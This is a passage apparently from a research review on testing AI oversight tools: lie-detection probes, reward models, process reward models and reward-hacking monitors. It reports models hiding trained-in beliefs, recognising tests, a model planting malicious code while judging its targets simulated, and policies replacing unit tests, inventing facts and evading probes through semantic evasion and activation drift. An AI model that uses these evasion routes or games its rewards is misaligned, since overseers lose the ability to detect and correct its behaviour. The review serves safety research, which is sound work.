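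The detector test included only responses where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The models were also tested for the belief on tasks unlike those used in training. For example, one task asked the gender models for a French translation in which the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On such tasks, the better pair of gender models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time.

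| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it has just lied. The fourth detector, a language model that reads both the reasoning and the answer, scored 0.82 on trained-in lies. That score is partly due to how the responses were selected, because Cooney and colleagues had removed those whose reasoning did not reveal what the model believed.

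Part of the loss comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector in the table flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the Apollo probe did barely better than guessing on trained-in lies, though its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked them somewhat above honest answers. The probe's developers had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure was 73%.

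The Apollo probe and the 50 questions still did poorly when the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt instead of training it in, so they seem unsuited to this kind of secret. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it uses.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their method. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so their test can include only lies that some method can already expose. The test therefore cannot show whether lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning are harder for probes to detect.

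### Probes trained on more varied falsehoods

Probes did better with a much larger training set in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so labellers don't have to guess what the model believes. Two of the four probe designs read several layers and many words at once instead of a single point.

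At test time, the researchers add a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer and use the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out, which should remove the effect of some of the traces that caused errors in earlier probes.

In simulated computer work, the best probe detected sabotage with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than the main comparison monitor. However, the sabotage was planted, because the agents' instructions gave them a hidden side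 task.

*Telling FIBS* also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. One test established a belief before applying pressure:

1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question ten times in neutral conditions and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time.
2. They added a hint that pointed to a different answer.
3. They tried each hinted question up to 16 times to collect one response that kept the original answer and one that switched.
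4. They counted the switched answer as deceptive and tested whether the probe could tell it from the other, with the model's reasoning removed.

One of the more complex probes was nearly perfect on all but the smallest Qwen models. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probability that the model would admit the hint's influence worked about as well as the probe. Ten identical answers are good evidence of what a model believed before the hint, but weaker evidence of what it believed afterwards, because a model that sees an answer key may reasonably change its belief. Smith and colleagues warned about this problem, which means the probe may have detected deference to a hint rather than lying.

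The closest thing to a natural test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China, not trained to lie for the study, often repeat the government's position. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the test included only answers that a judge scored as fully truthful or maximally deceptive, which excluded the subtle cases that the earlier DolusChat probe had missed. The judge also assessed whether an answer was false, which does not prove that the model knew it was.

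The new probes did well on most of the trained-in lies too. *Telling FIBS* used seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues and added an eighth. The clearest result came from two models that denied the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. The probe distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across the eight behaviours, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the model's own tendency to admit the lie. The probe is therefore useful here more because it works where a monitor that reads only the transcript cannot than because it outperforms the model's self-report.

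The main exception was the maths model, for which the probe's AUROC was 0.63. Further checks suggested that the model might not believe it had the hidden goal when asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its bad answers. This explanation is plausible, but if testers conclude from a probe's misses that the model was not lying, no miss can count against the probe. They need evidence of the model's beliefs that does not come from its activations.

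Researchers trained the eighth model to pursue a goal only when the prompt identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may not have believed it had the goal when talking to free users, so auditors posing as free users would have found nothing.

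None of these models was trained against the probes used to test it, so the results do not show what would happen if a developer used a probe's score as a training penalty.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A related problem for staged tests is that more capable models more often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a particular choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour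 better or worse.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will tell fewer spontaneous lies in staged tests of lie detectors, and perhaps different ones. It may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction, which makes its false statements doubtful examples of lying. If the lies in a test come from contrived scenarios while the honest responses come from ordinary conversations, a probe could learn to detect the contrived scenarios rather than the lies. Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might make its lies easy to detect in tests and lie more subtly in real use. They say nobody has directly studied this.

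Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an AISI test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

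Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Similarly, if a lie detector finds few lies in a staged test, the model may be honest or may have recognised the test. Drawing honest and dishonest responses from the same scenarios stops a probe from relying on how artificial a scenario seems, but the data will still lack lies that a model would tell only when it believed the stakes were real.

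## Reward models under fixed perturbations and under training

Few developers train a model against a lie-detecting probe, but reward models are used mainly for training, so adaptive manipulation arises in their ordinary use. If a reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the policy learns to give more answers of that kind.

### How a reward model learns to score answers

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula for learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training adjusts the scores, r, until the formula fits those choices as closely as possible:

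chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A's score is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. This also means that no particular score marks an answer as bad. Testers therefore usually give a reward model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and count how often the good one scores higher. This is the same measure as the paired AUROC for lie detectors, and guessing gives 50%.

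The method rewards any feature that preferred answers tend to share. For example, if people mostly chose the longer answer, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

### Changing the wording and breaking the answer

A fixed perturbation test looks for such mistakes by editing an answer and scoring it again:

change in score = score of edited answer − score of original answer

A reward model's score should barely change when an edit affects only the wording, and should clearly fall when an edit breaks the reasoning. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that gave every answer the same score would pass a test that used only wording edits.

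*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) focuses on edits that should not change which of two answers a reward model scores higher. It applies 28 transformations, such as paraphrases, typing errors and renamed variables in code, to RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs on which the leading reward models scored 95% or more. Because a typing error makes an answer slightly worse, it mostly alters both answers in a pair the same way and checks whether the better one still scores higher.

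All ten reward models lost accuracy, and some transformations pushed accuracy below 50%. Seven of the ten were classifiers that give each answer a score. The classifier that did best on the original pairs lost first place among the seven after 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original test did not reliably identify even the best model.

Some of the loss came from a formatting difference in the test set. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model still did well above chance, so it was using more than the format, but its original score had overstated how well it could check mathematics.

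Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

Although the reward model had trained only on paraphrases, it also became more robust to other planted changes. On difficult chat pairs, the average loss of accuracy from those other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. However, accuracy on the unaltered pairs dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%.

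RewardHackBench tests the opposite requirement, that a score should fall when an answer gets worse. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built it in *HARVE* from 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one faulty in each pair. For the 784 pairs on law and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. A language model then rewrote each sound answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The 13 types of fault include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats.

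Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, though the results varied widely by type of fault. GRM-Llama-3.2 averaged 74% and was right every time on one type of broken reasoning, but when the fault was a deleted caveat, it preferred the sound answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%). The other seven models scored between 40% and 77% on that type. The reward models may have learned to favor answers without caveats from people, who often like a confident answer. A policy trained on GRM-Llama-3.2's scores could raise its reward by leaving out caveats, and the reward model's low accuracy on that type would then matter more than its average.

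### Overoptimisation

Researchers had noticed for years that answers get worse if a policy trains too long against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers treated the score from a large "gold" reward model as the true quality of an answer. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

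They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

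KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between reward models. A higher α makes the early gain faster, and a higher β makes the gain turn into a loss sooner. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under the second.

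If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain then falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and to zero at d = 5. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Making the reward model larger or training it on more data generally raised the peak gold score. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Many developers penalise the policy for moving away from that point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers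 warn that this may depend on their settings.

A reward model's accuracy on the original policy's answers thus describes only the start of the curve. How far a developer can safely go beyond that depends partly on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model of the problem:

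largest gain in true quality ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation gains nothing more from the data. The researchers tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(ln M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although ln M fitted the smallest reward model about as well. Ignoring constants, the formula implies that increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The test selected or reweighted existing answers, so it does not establish that the same law holds when a policy is trained.

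### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed edits, a deliberate search and training as tests of process reward models. These models score each step of a solution as well as the whole. Developers use them to train other models on mathematics because a score for every step gives more guidance than a single score at the end.

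The models came from two families. Skywork's estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score after the last step. Qwen's looks for the first mistake, so they used the lowest score of any step:

Skywork: score of solution = score of last step

Qwen: score of solution = lowest score of any step

For the first level of pressure, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics problems. Four kinds of edit changed only the presentation, and four were meant to make the solution unsound or unrelated to its question. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score.

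| Edit | Score should | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | Hold | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Made wordier | Hold | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Made more concise | Hold | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reordered within a step | Hold | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Different question | Fall | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Different numbers in the question | Fall | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Unfounded assumption added | Fall | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question removed | Fall | −0.20 | −0.07 |

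Changes of presentation moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, so both models passed that half of the test. Results on the other half were uneven. The paper describes Skywork as reliably penalising a solution to a different question, typically by about 0.8, and Qwen as mostly missing the mismatch, but the averages in its table do not fit that description. Also, not every edit introduces a clear fault. In one example, the added assumption changes nothing in the calculation that follows, so a model that left its score unchanged might be right.

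For the second level, Tiwari and colleagues used the reward models' gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They searched using eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, and tested the strings on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

| Reward model | Average score before | With 100 added tokens |
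|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The small Skywork model failed badly, the larger one's score barely changed, and Qwen's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen resists this kind of attack, and suggest that the lowest-step rule protects it, because raising the score of one step can lower another's. However, the search may have failed to find a strong attack. Even on the eight solutions used for the search, the best 100-token string did worse than adding nothing, lowering Qwen's average from 0.66 to 0.44. Failed searches were a common reason for overestimating defences in image recognition.

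At the third level, reinforcement learning, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They ran the training once with Skywork-1.5B as the reward model and once with Qwen-7B, and separately checked the policy's final answers.

With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper summarises both runs as having rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, which slightly overstates the Skywork reward.

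The policy trained on Qwen's scores learned to stop after a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that looks for the first mistake gives it full marks.

Only Qwen-7B went through all three levels, and its results show that one adversarial test can reveal little about another. In the token search, the opponent had to disguise a solution that already contained an error, and the lowest-step rule made this difficult. In training, the policy could write anything, and under the same rule the safest choice was an answer with no substance. From the token search alone, a developer would have judged Qwen-7B the safest of the three to train with.

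The Skywork run also casts doubt on the fixed edits. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average Skywork-1.5B score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of the 0.395 gain from training, so that part came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was near zero, so little of it can have come from correct mathematics. In the fixed test, rephrasing had lowered Skywork scores by only 0.02 on average, though the comparison is not exact because that test used the 7-billion-parameter version. The drop was probably smaller because that test used ordinary solutions, whereas training had reinforced phrasings that the reward model overrates.

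The policy's accuracy might have stayed low even with a perfect reward, because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size and it had few correct solutions to build on. Scoring an empty answer 1.0 is still an error, but a stronger policy might have improved for a while before it began to exploit the reward model.

### Benchmark scores and training outcomes

Other studies used stronger policies, and training went well in some of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two process reward models that differed mainly in whether they had learned from human labels. When each model chose the best of eight solutions, the labelled version chose a correct one 60.0% of the time and the unlabelled version 60.1%. When each provided the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a policy specialised in mathematics, training collapsed in fewer than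 50 iterations with the labelled version but finished with no sign of reward hacking with the unlabelled one. The policy trained with the unlabelled version also did slightly better on all three tests than one rewarded for correct final answers.

However, when Gadetsky and colleagues trained a general-purpose policy of the same size, it exploited both reward models, including the unlabelled version, before the run ended. A closed-loop result therefore applies to a particular pairing of reward model and policy.

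*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split outside mathematics. Its two reward models were language models that write out reasons before choosing between answers. Their accuracies differed by at most one percentage point on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with one, but its average performance on science, coding, general tasks and following instructions collapsed when it was trained with the other, although the reward kept rising.

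The two reward models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the model that led to the collapse had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other model. The gap was just as clear on the other two benchmarks. Checking reasons might therefore give an earlier warning than checking verdicts. But this comparison involves only two reward models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

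A larger comparison suggests that a fixed test of reward models can help predict the results of training if it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how good the resulting policies were. Their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness, which matched what the policies were later tested on, explained more than 60%.

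*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good benchmark score is a reliable guide for best-of-n sampling, but is necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning. This is consistent with best-of-n putting less pressure on the reward model, since it can pick only from answers that the original policy writes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that even the model ranked first on RewardBench 2 rated optimised gibberish above answers by GPT-5, although it gave random gibberish low scores.

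Developers can also use training to find a weakness and then repair it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with process reward models that write out their checks. In early runs, the policies attached an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead. The reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then trained again, giving no reward to any solution that broke a few formatting rules, such as having exactly one final answer. The best policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for correct answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The rules are a check outside the reward model, like a separate monitor that penalises hacking. The second run was a fair test of the repair because the policy could look for a way around it.

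These training experiments used policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and most tested only a few reward models. A larger policy might find weaknesses that a smaller one misses, or it might solve more of the problems and so earn more of its reward legitimately. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation in policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to settle the question.

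Most of the experiments also used mathematics, where researchers can check answers against a key and see immediately when reward and accuracy diverge. Legal advice and essays have no answer key, so developers would need people to grade samples throughout training. Those graders may also overrate confident answers without caveats, as the reward model does.

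## Reward-hacking monitors before and during training

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and add a monitor to detect reward hacking. Running the monitor on finished transcripts doesn't affect the behaviour being checked. But if flagged answers lose reward during training, the training also favours hacks the monitor misses.

### Finding hacks in finished transcripts

HackBench, the set of 128 planted and 41 natural transcripts from *Aligning Autoresearch*, tests the first of these uses. The monitor reads a whole transcript with numbered commands and lists the ones that carry out the hack. The testers compare its list with the correct one, calculate precision, recall and F1 for each transcript, and average each score over all 169. They tested eight models, five of which appear here.

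| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

The best F1, 64.9%, is better than it sounds because the median transcript has only one hacking command. A monitor that flags that command and one innocent command gets an F1 of 67%. GLM-5.2 did worst even though it had inserted the planted hacks, so writing them seems to have given it little advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol had screened the transcripts for natural hacks, which may have helped its recall.

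*Aligning Autoresearch* gives only pooled scores, so we can't tell how much monitors' scores differ between planted and natural hacks. Claude Opus 5's F1 of 64.9% could come from scores of 70% on planted hacks and 49% on natural ones, or from 60% on planted hacks and 80% on natural ones. Every transcript contains a hack, so the test also doesn't measure how often a monitor flags an honest transcript.

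### A pooled score and a weak spot

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put hacks from eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six of those datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC on the pooled cases, 0.962. The stronger monitors did much worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of transcripts in which an agent uses tools over many turns. The table leaves out the sixth model, which was not tested on MALT.

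| Monitor | Accuracy, other four datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | AUROC, other four | AUROC, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The first four monitors lost 10.7 to 15.9 points of accuracy and 25 to 28 points of recall. MALT and TRACE supply less than a fifth of the cases, so the pooled score barely reflects these losses.

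Quan and colleagues do not attribute the loss to tool use itself. The two groups of datasets also differ in their tasks, transcript lengths and mix of hacks, and in how the hacks were elicited and how people or programs checked the labels. Poor labels, for example, would make a dataset look harder than it is.

These results also don't compare planted with natural cases. TRACE contains only prompted hacks, while MALT has both prompted and unprompted ones. Of the six datasets, only Countdown-Code consists entirely of unprompted hacks, and the first four monitors in the table classified at least 98% of its cases correctly. Its hacks are all blatant and of the same kind: a model playing an arithmetic game removes a check from the test file. Natural hacks can therefore be easy to catch if they are blatant enough.

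In the same study, researchers also trained a small monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, on labelled cases. When the training data included all six datasets, its AUROC on new cases from those datasets was 0.997. When they left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895. On one of the omitted datasets, training lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. A developer who tested only on new cases from the training datasets would have missed this drop.

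A monitor's test result also depends on which parts of the transcript it reads. Removing the monitored models' reasoning raised the AUROC of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950.

### Three tasks where hacking arises unprompted

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. They built three training tasks on which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to hack the reward without instruction or preparatory training.

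| Task | What earns reward | How the model hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that runs and passes the tests | Replaces the tests with its own |
| Patients' medical questions | Agreeing with a doctor's answer, or, for half the reward, with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agrees with the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share that are true, and quality | Invents facts |

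On the biographies, training without a monitor raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that the researchers' checker could confirm from Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%.

The researchers trained the model ten times under each set of conditions, each time with a different seed, a number that mainly determines the order of the training data. On the standard programming problems, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. These hacks are natural because nobody wrote or requested them, although the researchers left the flaw in the task on purpose. When the reward includes a monitor's penalty, the hacks that spread are adaptive.

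The main experiments used the programming task and two kinds of monitor: a probe trained on other collections of deceptive and sycophantic answers, and a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B. The judge received a general description of reward hacking and the grading process that did not mention the flaw. The policy's penalty for being flagged equaled its reward for passing the tests.

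| Monitor before training | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Innocent answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |

Most runs still ended in hacking under either penalty. The policy trained with the judge solved slightly more test problems than the untrained model, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Training on a version of the task without the flaw worked much better.

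The training method helps explain how missed hacks spread. For each problem, the policy writes 16 answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If several are hacks, the ones the monitor misses score highest, so the policy learns to write more like them.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

To find out how much of the failure was due to low accuracy, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose errors a policy could not exploit. They took the correct label for each answer and reversed some at random. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy catches 90% of hacks and flags 10% of honest answers. Because the errors are random, no style of hack is more likely to get through than another.

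Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the policy's performance. Accuracy before training therefore poorly predicted how useful a monitor was during training.

The expected rewards show what even an unexploitable monitor has to achieve. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3, and a flag costs 3. A successful hack always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passed about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread. With the 90% monitor, the average rewards are

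hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying to solve the problem earns more reward. But with the 70% monitor, hacking earns more than trying (1.4 versus 0.65), even though the policy cannot learn to predict the monitor's errors.

More generally, let t be the monitor's true-positive rate, f its false-positive rate, s the share of problems that the policy can solve honestly, and k the penalty divided by the reward for passing. Trying pays better than hacking when

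k × (t − f) > 1 − s

Here k is 1 and s is 0.35, so t − f has to exceed 0.65. That difference is 0.80 for the 90% monitor and 0.40 for the 70% monitor. At the rates measured before training, it is about 0.41 for the probe and 0.64 for the judge, so neither real monitor made honest work earn more reward than hacking, even before the policy had adapted to it.

The simulated 90% monitor catches many more hacks than the judge, so its advantage could come from higher recall instead of random errors. But the 70% monitor has only slightly higher recall than the judge and flags far more honest answers. Under the formula, the judge should therefore have done clearly better than the 70% monitor if its errors had stayed random. It did no better, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

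Differences in average reward don't fully explain whether a run ends in hacking. Without a monitor, a successful hack always earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt, yet only 60% of unmonitored runs on easier problems ended in hacking. The model could solve about half of these problems at the start, compared with 20% of the standard ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that more frequent correct answers give the policy something other than hacking to learn from. If most of the 16 answers in a group already pass, a hack earns little more than the group's average.

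Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost identically as judges before training. Both had about 85% accuracy and caught 67% of hacks, with false-positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%. But after training, policies penalised by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of test problems, compared with 19.4% for those penalised by GLM 5.1. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though the researchers tested only four judges.

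A second judge not used in training would have helped only somewhat. In three runs where Qwen3 235B was the penalising judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so they seem to share many of its weaknesses.

### How a policy evades a probe

A policy can get past a probe by writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start (semantic evasion). Its activations can also change so that the same text receives a different score, usually a lower one (representation drift).

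To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran each answer through both the trained model and the original one, and applied the probe to each set of activations:

drift = score from the trained model − score from the original model

Since the text is the same, any difference comes from the activations. A negative difference means training has lowered the probe's score. If a hack already gets a low score from the original model's activations, the evasion is semantic.

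In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion appeared before drift. Drift appeared only after hacking had become common, so a developer who examined only the final model might wrongly blame drift for the failure. The penalty alone was enough for the policy to learn either kind of evasion, without access to the probe's workings.

Drift was large at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent at an early layer. At later layers, the scores rose slightly. A second probe at a distant layer might therefore still work against drift, but it would help less against semantic evasion if it were trained on the same examples as the first.

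Drift can also occur without hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the monitor flagged about 60% of answers early in training, although none were hacks. Drift then brought the flag rate close to zero, which made the monitor more accurate on the answers the policy was writing. The flag rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a fall comes from fewer hacks, fewer false alarms or more missed hacks.

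### Penalties, screening and definitions

According to the formula, a larger penalty (a higher k) can make up for a weak monitor. Wong and colleagues did find less hacking when the monitor had more influence on the reward (correlation −0.65). When penalties were light or rare, the policy hacked despite them. But more influence also brought somewhat more drift. With a doubled penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that didn't attempt the problem. The researchers count this as a way of hacking the monitor. This behavior resembles that of the policy that stopped after one sentence because a process reward model gave that sentence full marks.

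Screening is a gentler option that leaves flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. With the probe, screening eliminated drift, presumably because changing the activations no longer helped the policy avoid a penalty. But hacking still spread through semantic evasion. Screening with the judge had no benefit.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so the policy still learned to replace the tests. A more accurate monitor would not have fixed this, because the definition of a hack was too narrow.

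For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers combined several changes: they used easier problems, switched to a stronger judge (or, for the probe, to screening), and lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more. The table compares hacking rates after training with those of unmonitored runs.

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | With the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
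| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

The biography probe had a recall of 68% in testing but caught only about 30% of the hacks as they spread during training. The policy may have learned to evade the probe, or the policy's invented facts may have differed from the probe's training examples for reasons unrelated to evasion.

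All these results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, on tasks with flaws the researchers already knew about. A larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor. In real training, developers would also have to label kinds of hacks they had not anticipated.

### Monitors built for the expected hack

Monitors did better when their developers knew which hacks to expect. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on answers from three of the unmonitored programming runs, where they could see which answers were hacks. This probe was 94% accurate. When they repeated the three runs with it as a penalty, none ended in hacking and the average drift was zero.

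The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven other seeds, but drift in those runs averaged −0.32, at least as strong as the −0.24 for the general probe. A developer who watched only the hacking rate would have seen a complete success and missed the change in the probe's scores. Building such a probe also requires letting training go wrong, labelling the results, and starting again with the data in the same order. The researchers think this would probably be too expensive for most real training.

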